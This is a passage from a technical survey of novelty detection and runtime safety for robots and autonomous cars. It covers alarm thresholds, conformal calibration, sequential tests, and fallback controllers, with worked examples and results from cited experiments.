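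where y is the collision prediction, w stands for the predictor's weights and D is the training data. The integral over w is the part that an ensemble or dropout already estimates. If the decoded images differ only in the colour of the ceiling, the predictions agree. If some contain an obstacle and others do not, the predictions spread out. The robot asks for help when μ − βσ is less than two seconds, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted times over 100 samples. A larger β makes it more cautious.

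The researchers trained the system on about 53,000 short drives by a remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on about 29,000 in another. The table shows the share of crashes avoided when the car drives itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood only | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Single predictor | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Single predictor + VAE images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
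| Dropout | 82.0% | 74.9% | 56.8% |
| Dropout + VAE images | 88.9% | 79.1% | 56.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble + VAE images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The pure novelty detector in the first row did worse than asking for help at random, which would avert roughly half the crashes if done half the time. Its score may be low just before the car hits a wall, because a wall filling the camera's view is plain and easy to reconstruct. Combining this score with the single predictor's stopping rule reduced the share of crashes averted at 90% autonomy from 50.7% to 7.6%.

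The VAE images improved results by up to about seven percentage points when the car asked for help often. At 90% autonomy they made almost no difference, and the ensemble did slightly better without them. Replacing the single predictor with an ensemble had a much larger effect at that level, which is further evidence that ensembles can be useful in an unfamiliar building. These figures all come from recorded drives and assume that every request for help prevents the crash.

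The method also depends on the encoder, which processes the unfamiliar image first. A VAE trained without traffic cones might decode a cone as empty floor, and the predictor would then miss the possible collision. In a simulated example, the uncertainty rose when a cone came into view, but McAllister and colleagues do not guarantee that it would for other objects.

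## Turning a score into an alarm

A detector needs a threshold before its score can trigger a fallback. Examples of novel inputs are scarce, so engineers usually set the threshold from familiar data alone, by deciding how many false alarms they will accept.

### Percentiles and fitted tails

The simplest method is to run the detector on familiar recordings and set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of their scores. At the 95th percentile, 5% of those recordings score above the threshold. The detector should not have trained on them, because an autoencoder reconstructs its own training images unusually well and the threshold would come out too low. Holding recordings back can leave too few for training, though. Clifton and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines that transmit only a few measurements per flight, all of which the detector may need for training.

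At a 5% false alarm rate, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce 1.5 false alarms a second on average. Reducing that to one an hour would require a threshold that only one familiar frame in 108,000 exceeds. An engineer with 10,000 calibration frames cannot estimate that threshold directly from the data and has to extrapolate.

For SelfOracle, Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella do this by fitting a Gamma distribution to their autoencoder's errors. If the error at each pixel is roughly Gaussian, the average of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution, with density

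f(x) = bᵃ xᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bx) / Γ(a).

For one variational autoencoder, the best-fitting gamma distribution had shape a = 15 and rate b = 392, with a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is the error above which the fitted distribution's upper tail equals the chosen false alarm rate, which gives 0.056 for 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. These thresholds depend on the assumed distribution. When Stocco and colleagues used the same procedure with a score based on image features, 3.7% of familiar windows raised an alarm at the threshold meant for 1%.

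Extreme value theory fits only the largest scores. For many distributions, the amount y by which a score S exceeds a high level u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(S > u + y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. Suppose 2% of familiar frames score above u and the engineer wants a false alarm rate of 0.01%. If ξ is close to 0, the threshold should be 5.3σ above u, but if ξ is 0.2 it should be 9.4σ above. A small error in ξ can therefore cause many false alarms or missed detections.

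### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any shape for the distribution. The split version works as follows:

1. Divide the familiar data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train the detector on the training set only.
3. Compute the novelty scores of the calibration examples and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th score in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
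5. Raise an alarm when a new input scores above the threshold.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the guarantee that a new familiar input raises an alarm with probability at most α. The new input must be exchangeable with the n calibration examples, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th score, and the new score has a 50 in 1,000 chance of ranking above it.

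The extra 1 in the formula counts the new input, and it matters when the calibration set is small. With 19 examples, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the highest calibration score. With fewer than 19, the guarantee holds only if the detector never raises an alarm.

An equivalent method is to compute a p-value for each new score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and raise an alarm when p is at most α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, about one calibration set in 40 leads to a false alarm rate above 10%. A manufacturer with an unlucky set would have that problem in every car. Bates and colleagues correct the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share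 of calibration sets, such as 95%, but this sometimes makes the detector miss more outliers.

The guarantee covers only the rate of false alarms, not how many novel inputs the detector catches. A detector that outputs random numbers would also meet it, but at α = 0.05 it would catch only about 5% of novel inputs.

### False alarms when novelty is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is novel, the detection rate is 97% and the false alarm rate is 5%. In 10,000 frames, the detector raises an average of 0.97 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.05 = 499.95 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 516 is true. At 30 frames a second, it raises about 1.5 false alarms every second.

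For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0097%. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires more than 10,000 exchangeable calibration examples. The detection rate would also have to stay at 97%, which is unlikely if the scores of familiar and novel frames overlap much.

It helps to express false alarm rates in units of time. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a threshold that gives about one false alarm every three hours on data sampled every 10 seconds, or one in 1,080 samples. The same rate per sample would produce a false alarm about every 36 seconds on a camera running at 30 frames per second.

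*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, when there are many inputs to test at once. Engineers can do this when they search a day's recordings for unusual scenes. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which chooses a cutoff after ranking all the p-values in a batch, controls this rate on average. The procedure needs the whole batch, so it doesn't suit a moving car, which has to respond sooner.

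### Thresholds for whole trajectories

When a robot arm picks up a cup, its hand often hides the cup, so the novelty score may rise at the same point in every successful run. A threshold that changes over time can allow for this. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) uses one for a navigating robot, and FAIL-Detect uses a similar method for robot arms.

They first split the calibration trajectories into two groups. The first group provides the average score μₜ at each time step t. For each trajectory j in the second group, they find the largest deviation above that average,

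dⱼ = maxₜ (sⱼ,ₜ − μₜ),

and set the margin w to the (1 − α) quantile of these deviations. The robot raises an alarm as soon as its score exceeds μₜ + w.

Suppose the average score is 1 while the arm approaches the cup, 4 during the grasp and 1 while it lifts the cup. If the second group has 19 runs and α is 5%, w is the largest of the 19 deviations, say 1.5. The thresholds are then 2.5, 5.5 and 2.5. A score of 4 is normal during the grasp but raises an alarm during the lift, where a single threshold of 5.5 would miss it.

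The guarantee now applies to the whole run, so at most a share α of normal runs will raise any alarm, however many frames they contain. But each run counts as only one calibration example, so a guarantee of 1% needs at least 99 runs in the second group. The exact guarantee also needs the correction for the new example. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and describes its false alarm level as approximate.

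Other systems change the margin or drop the average. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) lets the margin vary over time and between patches of the image. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a simpler, more conservative method that computes one constant threshold from the highest score in each calibration run. Runs also differ in length, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) extends short runs by repeating their final score, while *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) trims its videos to equal length.

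### Video frames and new towns

Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would turn smooth motion into a jumble. If one frame has a high score, the next one probably does too. The long-run false alarm rate may still be close to 5%, but the alarms come in bursts. If the average is 90 a minute, all 90 could come within three seconds. The calibration set is also effectively smaller than its frame count, since ten minutes of video contain 18,000 frames but perhaps only a few dozen different scenes.

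*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) avoids the problem by reducing each run to one number, so only the runs have to be exchangeable. Wang and colleagues cut their recordings into segments and argue that the segments are exchangeable because each segment's score depends only on its own images. This does not follow, because two segments from the same corridor share its lighting and walls, so a high score in one makes a high score in the other more likely.

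Moving to a new town breaks the assumption in a different way. The streets look different, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. If the engineers set the threshold so that 5% of harmless frames would trigger an alarm, 20% might do so in the new town.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a similar effect on images, text and documents. Thresholds calibrated on training data for a 10% false alarm rate produced an average rate of 19.4%, but calibrating them on held-out data from the new distribution brought the rate to 10.0%.

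Retraining the controller may also invalidate the threshold, because a new controller can move the robot to different positions and so change its camera images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore requires calibration and test runs to come from the same closed-loop distribution. However, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that split conformal prediction still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one, for many non-exchangeable processes.

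### Combining evidence over time

A real change in conditions usually lasts for many frames, whereas a reflection may affect only one. Averaging the last k scores reduces the effect of single odd frames but delays true alarms. Suppose familiar frames score 0.04, the threshold is 0.065 and k is 10. One odd frame must score above 0.29 to trigger an alarm. If fog raises every score to 0.10, the alarm comes after five frames. If thinner fog raises them only to 0.07, it comes after nine.

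A score that rises to 0.06 and stays there would never trigger this alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect it by adding up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − δ),

with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. If δ is 0.05, familiar frames keep the sum at zero, while each frame that scores 0.06 adds 0.01. With τ = 0.1, the alarm comes after about ten such frames. A higher τ prevents more false alarms but makes every true alarm later.

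Repeated testing also causes false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that someone who checks a model every day and reacts to any p-value below 0.05 will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. Combining p-values does not necessarily help. Fisher's test, which uses their product, should have a false alarm rate of 5% at its usual setting. But Bates and colleagues show that with conformal p-values the rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

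A test martingale is designed for repeated testing. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each new p-value. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, the game is fair. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off on familiar data.

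### The martingale test of Cai and Koutsoukos

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a martingale that grows when there are many small p-values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

For a fixed ε of 0.5, each p-value multiplies M by 0.5/√p. Five p-values of 0.01 multiply it by 3,125, while five of 0.5 multiply it by about 0.18. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the designer does not have to choose one.

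Because neighbouring frames are similar, a martingale over a whole drive would keep growing even in familiar conditions. Their first detector therefore uses only the last N frames and takes its scores from Deep SVDD, the network that maps familiar images into a small sphere. They assume that frames within such a short window are exchangeable.

The second detector draws N codes from a variational autoencoder for each image, computes a reconstruction error and a p-value for each code, and then applies a CUSUM to log M. Cai and Koutsoukos treat these p-values as independent, but they all come from the same image, so most of them will be small if the network reconstructs that image badly. In one run under familiar conditions, a speed-limit sign had this effect, and M rose until the car had passed the sign. The 1/c bound therefore does not strictly apply to either detector.

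They tested both in a simulated emergency braking system. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The training images included rain up to level 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. The rain stayed below that level in 108 test runs and gradually rose above it in 92. In one of those 92 runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

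The table gives the results for the Deep SVDD detector, which caught all 92 cases at every setting. The delay is the average time between the rain passing level 20 and the alarm.

| Frames in window | Threshold on log M | Familiar runs with a false alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 of 108 | 0.76 s |
| 5 | 9 | 1 of 108 | 1.04 s |
| 10 | 12 | 1 of 108 | 0.72 s |
| 10 | 14 | 0 of 108 | 0.89 s |
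| 20 | 16 | 1 of 108 | 0.60 s |
| 20 | 17 | 0 of 108 | 0.66 s |

For each window size, the higher threshold gave one fewer false alarm but a longer delay. The longest window had the shortest delays, probably because it contains more evidence and allows a threshold that is low for its size. At these speeds, the car travels about 26 metres during each second of delay.

The false alarm results are limited evidence because the 108 familiar runs, which typically lasted about seven seconds each, add up to only about 13 minutes of driving. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the settings by searching for short delays, apparently on the same runs. Computing time also limits the autoencoder version, which took 75 milliseconds to process 20 samples, while a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. Deep SVDD took about 2.2 milliseconds for any window size.

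In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a driving network. The training and calibration images were a random split of 633 pictures. The method flagged all 105 runs with painted lines, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

### Adapting to drift

One response to a changing environment is to let the threshold adjust itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

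qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where qₜ is the threshold, eₜ is 1 if there is an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet frame lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate is α, whatever happens to the scores.

This also means the detector adapts to faults. If every score suddenly rises by 1 and η is 0.01, the fault causes about 100 extra alarms. At 30 frames a second, they could all occur within four seconds, after which the alarm rate returns to normal even though the fault is still there. Slow faults are harder to notice. If dirt on a lens raises the score by 0.0001 per frame and α is 5%, the alarm rate is only 6%, even though the score rises by 10.8 in an hour.

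Atarmla proves that this problem affects any detector that must tolerate drift in either direction. If the detector must tolerate drift up to a certain speed, it can miss a fault that moves the score at up to twice that speed. For example, a harmless downward drift plus a fault that pushes the score upward twice as fast looks exactly like a harmless upward drift.

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, instead changes how much each calibration example counts. If a tenth of the calibration frames show rain but half of the new frames do, each rainy calibration frame gets nine times the weight of a dry one. This handles mild changes in the mix of inputs, but not snow if the calibration set contains none. The martingale should then grow and trigger an alarm. The method is difficult to use on a moving car because its scores compare predictions with correct answers, and nobody supplies the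 correct steering angle while the car drives itself.

Balachandran studies detectors that update themselves without labels. Some keep a set of novel examples, which they expand with inputs that look novel. When novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs came to make up more than 90% of this set, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Checking each addition against a fixed reserve of familiar data prevented the collapse.

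He also proposes a way to recalibrate the threshold on unlabelled new data, even when some of it is novel. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, but the median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with perfect knowledge would achieve. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since without labels a harmless drift can look identical to an influx of novel inputs. When the two look identical, 5% of inputs are novel and the limit on false alarms is 10%, no method can guarantee catching more than 69% of the novel inputs.

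## What the machine does after an alarm

An alarm makes a machine safer only if the behaviour that follows is safe and starts soon enough. Engineers faced this problem long before they used learned controllers, and one common solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler controller that engineers can verify as its backup. Switching logic checks the machine's state in every control cycle and selects the controller. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

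The simple controller can keep the machine safe only from a limited set of states, R, so the switch has to happen while the machine is in R. The untrusted controller may therefore act for another cycle only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is also in R. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall five metres away is outside R, and no controller can stop it in time.

Simplex normally checks physical quantities such as position and speed, while a novelty detector checks how familiar the input looks. A car can be in danger on a familiar road, or safe on an empty road that looks strange. A novelty alarm is a reason to distrust the learned controller, but it does not show whether the fallback can still work.

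### Stopping distance

For a car whose fallback is to brake, R depends mainly on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The car needs

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it travels 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, or 26.25 metres in total.

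The delay includes the wait for the next camera frame, the detector's computing time, any averaging over frames and the brakes' response time. If the alarm rule needs nine more frames from a camera that records ten a second, the car travels another 13.5 metres. Bad weather can also lengthen the braking distance. If rain halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the total stopping distance rises to 45 metres.

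An engineer can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If the detector reliably flags an obstacle only within 20 metres, a car with the original brakes and delay must stay below about 12.8 m/s.

### A small robot that sometimes stopped too late

Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, tested an emergency stop on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. The robot's Raspberry Pi 3B+ had to run the novelty detector and the steering software at the same time. The detector was a variational autoencoder (VAE) that used the KL divergence of its code as the novelty score. They trained it on 2,350 images of real roads and then on about 620 images of the robot's own track. An image counted as familiar if the lane ahead was clear.

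The researchers placed an obstacle in the lane 70 cm from the robot's starting position and let the robot drive towards it. They defined the 60 cm in front of the robot as the risk zone, where an obstacle required a stop. An alarm set both wheel speeds to zero. They made 40 runs, ten with each of four obstacles.

The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%) and hit the obstacle in the other five. The median stopping position was 14.5 cm from the obstacle. In 20 of the successful runs the robot stopped within 20 cm of the obstacle, and in two it stopped before the obstacle entered the risk zone.

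In every run, including the five that ended in collisions, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold. In the collisions, the result came too late. The detector took a median of 0.542 seconds per image, during which the camera produced about 16 frames. The detector always took the latest frame and skipped the others. If an obstacle appeared just after the detector had taken a frame, the detector could flag it only after finishing that frame and processing a new one. The table gives the processing times for the last two images the detector handled before each collision and their sum, which is roughly the longest such delay.

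| Collision | Second-last run | Last run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.202 s | 1.328 s | 2.530 s |
| 2 | 0.721 s | 0.846 s | 1.567 s |
| 3 | 0.885 s | 0.830 s | 1.715 s |
| 4 | 0.664 s | 0.621 s | 1.285 s |
| 5 | 0.747 s | 1.073 s | 1.820 s |

All ten runs took longer than the median. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time by comparison. Yuhas and colleagues blame the operating system, a version of Linux that does not guarantee when a program will finish, and recommend a real-time system for safety-critical uses. A faster detector would also help. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) describes a Duckiebot detector that can discard the decoder after training because the KL score needs only the encoder.

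The researchers also used the recorded scores to calculate where the robot would have stopped with other thresholds, but they didn't drive it with those thresholds. Lower thresholds moved the projected stops farther from the obstacle. According to Duckietown's summary of the experiment, *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, this could reduce or even eliminate collisions, but the robot would also stop more often when the obstacle was still outside the risk zone.

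The original threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so about one clear-lane image in five would have triggered a stop. The robot had only 10 cm to travel before the obstacle entered the risk zone, which left little opportunity for false alarms. The steering software used conventional image processing instead of a learned controller. The experiment is therefore good evidence about delays on a small computer, but it does not show how often a detector would prevent accidents caused by a learned controller's mistakes.

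### Asking a person

A robot arm that can safely pause may be able to ask for help instead of giving up on its task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains an ensemble of controllers on human demonstrations and uses the variance of their actions as the novelty score. When the score is too high, the robot asks a person to take over by remote control, and it later learns from what the person did.

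Novelty alone would miss some of the moments when the robot needs help. Inserting a peg into a hole may be a familiar step that the robot still often gets wrong because it requires great precision. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates risk,

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with later success counting for slightly less. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only in familiar states, since the network that produces it also learned from limited data.

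The person gives back control when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below a stricter threshold than the one that triggered the request. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from passing back and forth when the risk fluctuates around either one.

The user sets the thresholds by choosing what share of time steps should trigger a request. If the user chooses 5%, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from states the robot has already visited. The two criteria may flag different states, so together they could flag up to 10% of the visited states.

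The burden on the supervisor is the number of interventions multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the average length of an intervention. If each switch takes ten time steps, the burden is 90 steps for three interventions of 20 steps each but 70 for one intervention of 60 steps, even though the person performs the same number of actions in both cases.

With ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task when it could still ask for help after training. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80% compared with the next best method. These tasks allow time to hand control to a person, which a car approaching an obstacle may not have.

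### Keeping a recovery plan ready

Some machines cannot simply stop. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and even a controlled landing is dangerous over a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, solve this problem by restricting what the machine does before the alarm. Their method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again.

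At each step, it works as follows:

1. Compute a normal plan that uses the learned vision system, and a recovery plan that uses only sensors expected to keep working.
2. Require the recovery plan to end in a recovery set, a group of states where the machine can stay safe without the vision system. For a drone, this could be any landed position away from the road.
3. Check that the recovery plan is safe for every disturbance and vision error within the assumed limits.
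4. Require both plans to begin with the same action, then carry out that action.
5. If an alarm comes at the next step, follow the rest of the recovery plan that is already in memory.

If 𝓡ₖ contains every state the machine could be in after k steps of the recovery plan, the controller requires 𝓡ₖ ⊆ X for k = 0 to T and 𝓡_{T+1} ⊆ X_R, where X is the set of allowed states and X_R is the recovery set. The shared first action ensures that one more normal step does not make the recovery plan impossible.

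In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where landing was forbidden. The new controller first kept a landing site on the near side within reach, then slowed the drone down until it found a plan that would take it to the far side even without vision. With a controller that looked for a recovery plan only after vision failed, the drone came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its vision during a landing. It flew back up with the new controller, but crashed with one that assumed vision would always work. Both simulations used a perfect failure detector, so they test only the planning.

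A third simulation included a real novelty score, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An aircraft taxied along a runway while a network estimated its position from camera images. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the weather could turn bad during the tests. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on cases where the network's error had become too large. This limits the rate of missed failures, whereas the usual conformal threshold limits the rate of false alarms. Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, the method therefore needs examples of failure. A limit of 5% requires at least 20. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs with an alarm would have failed without the fallback. False alarms were close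 to zero even with a limit of 5%.

The guarantee assumes that the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions in use as during calibration. The method also needs a model of the aircraft's motion, limits on disturbances such as wind, and some sensors that the novelty does not affect. The aircraft cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so an alarm caused by a passing shower would end the trip.

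### Choosing a fallback with a language model

One fixed fallback may not suit every emergency. A drone with several landing sites should avoid one that is on fire, for example, but its designers cannot list every such case in advance. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, presents AESOP, a system that chooses a fallback to suit the situation. A language model first turns a description of the scene into numerical features, which a fast detector compares with those of descriptions of normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model determines whether the machine needs a fallback and selects one if so.

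The controller keeps several recovery plans feasible while the language model works. If an answer takes two seconds, a drone flying at 10 m/s could travel 20 metres, so every candidate landing site must still be within reach when the answer arrives. The language model can choose only among these plans. It could still choose badly and send the drone to a burning roof, but it could not choose a manoeuvre that the drone is physically unable to complete.

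*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal operation, it periodically uses models that process images and text to identify places to retreat to and dangers to avoid. After an alarm, a faster planner finds a route to one of these places. The researchers tested FORTRESS in simulation and on a real drone.

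Both systems handle situations that a fixed rule would not cover, but their fallback depends on another large learned model. Simplex requires a reserve controller simple enough to verify. In AESOP, the planner that keeps the fallback options available comes close to that standard, but the language model's choice among them does not.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states

A robot can also use novelty to decide where to go, without waiting for a score to cross a threshold. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) applies this to a robot that plans by using a world model to predict the results of many action sequences. Some plans may look successful only because the model predicts poorly in situations absent from its training data.

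They therefore add a penalty from a VAE trained on the same data as the world model. The cost of a plan is

L = L_goal + w Σᵢ Eᵢ,

where L_goal measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, Eᵢ is the VAE's reconstruction error for the predicted state after action i, and w is the weight of the penalty. If one plan has a goal error of 1 and a total reconstruction error of 8, and another has 2 and 2, the planner prefers the first when w is 0. With w = 0.25 the costs are 3 and 2.5, so it chooses the more familiar plan.

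The researchers tested this in simulations where a robot arm pushed grains, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. They deliberately used small training sets. The table gives the average distance between the final shape and the goal over five scenes per task, so lower is better.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
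| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The penalty helped with the rope and cloth at every weight, but the best weight varied between tasks. With the grains, the gain was small, and a weight of 0.125 made the result worse. Five scenes are too few to settle which weight is best. Jing and Boularias also acknowledge that the penalty makes the robot avoid unseen states even when one might lead to a better solution. The penalty can only affect novelty caused by the robot's own actions, so it doesn't help when a person unexpectedly steps into the robot's path.

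*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) uses novelty to choose actions during an emergency. The detector uses the recent trend in a VAE's reconstruction error to predict the error a short time ahead, and raises an alarm if the predicted errors exceed a threshold. The system then tries actions, measures how quickly the error changes after each one and uses the results to choose the next. In a simulated car, it needed about 30 measurements and less than two seconds to work out how to avoid objects that were not in its training.

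The method minimises the rate at which the error rises because some situations offer no way to reduce the error itself. If a car cannot steer around an obstacle, the obstacle will keep growing in the image, but braking makes it grow more slowly. The method's weakness is that it assumes familiar scenes are safe. An autoencoder can reconstruct a plain wall very well, so a car that follows a falling error could in principle drive towards one. At 15 m/s, a car could also travel 30 metres in the two seconds before it settles on a response.

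### Widening the safety margin

Another response is to keep going but stay farther from obstacles. This requires a safety filter, which changes the controller's command as little as possible while keeping the machine away from danger. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. They allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

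where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 0.75 per second. A robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, but at 0.2 metres the limit is 0.15 m/s.

The filter fails if the robot is wrong about where the wall is. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) therefore add a margin that grows with the novelty of the input to allow for errors in the learned vision system. On familiar data, they find the largest ratio φ of the actual error to the novelty score U. For a new input, they assume an error of up to φU. If φ is 0.1 metres per unit of novelty, a score of 2 gives a margin of 0.2 metres and a score of 15 gives a margin of 1.5 metres.

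The test used a simulated racing car that estimated an obstacle's position from laser scans. The network was trained on small circular obstacles and then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. One version of the filter took its novelty score from an ensemble, and the other used SCOD, which is based on how a single trained network responds to small changes in its weights. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

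| Filter and obstacles | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, familiar circles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard filter, new shapes | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Wider margin with SCOD, new shapes | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Wider margin with ensemble, new shapes | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both versions prevented every collision, but the one with the ensemble left the car stuck in two-thirds of the runs. The ensemble was the better novelty detector, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956 for SCOD. Its scores rose so sharply on the new shapes that the margins became too wide for the car to pass the obstacle. A filter that uses the size of the score works well only if the score grows roughly in proportion to the error, and AUROC does not measure this.

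The SCOD margins were often too small to cover the actual error. The car never crashed, but the true distance to the obstacle fell within the predicted range only 21% of the time. The method also depends on removing unusual examples from the calibration data. When Yun and Azizan left them in, the share of successful runs with SCOD fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

In another simulation, a four-legged robot had learned to see a sphere in clear conditions and then faced a cube in artificial fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs under the standard filter and in none under either version of the new filter. It had no destination in this test, so the result does not show whether it could still have done anything useful.

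### A filter without a novelty signal

A safety filter can also run all the time, without measuring novelty. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of such a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A learned controller used laser scans and camera depth images to choose a walking velocity, which the filter then adjusted to avoid obstacles.

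The filter divides the laser measurements into a grid of 5 cm squares, removes the ground and marks the occupied squares. It widens the occupied areas by the robot's radius and computes a smooth function h that is zero at their edges and positive in free space. Any object that reflects the laser occupies some squares, so the filter doesn't need to recognise it or compare it with training data.

The robot walked between ten pairs of points in three settings, with and without the filter. The familiar obstacles were solid, simple shapes, and the unfamiliar ones were ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out. In the hardest setting, thin tubes hung at head height, where the laser could barely detect them.

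| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Average time without filter | Average time with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal every time. Two collisions in ten runs without the filter and none with it could be chance, but the combined result for the two harder settings, six collisions in twenty runs against none, is more convincing. The filter also slowed the robot in all three settings, including the familiar one, where it prevented no collisions.

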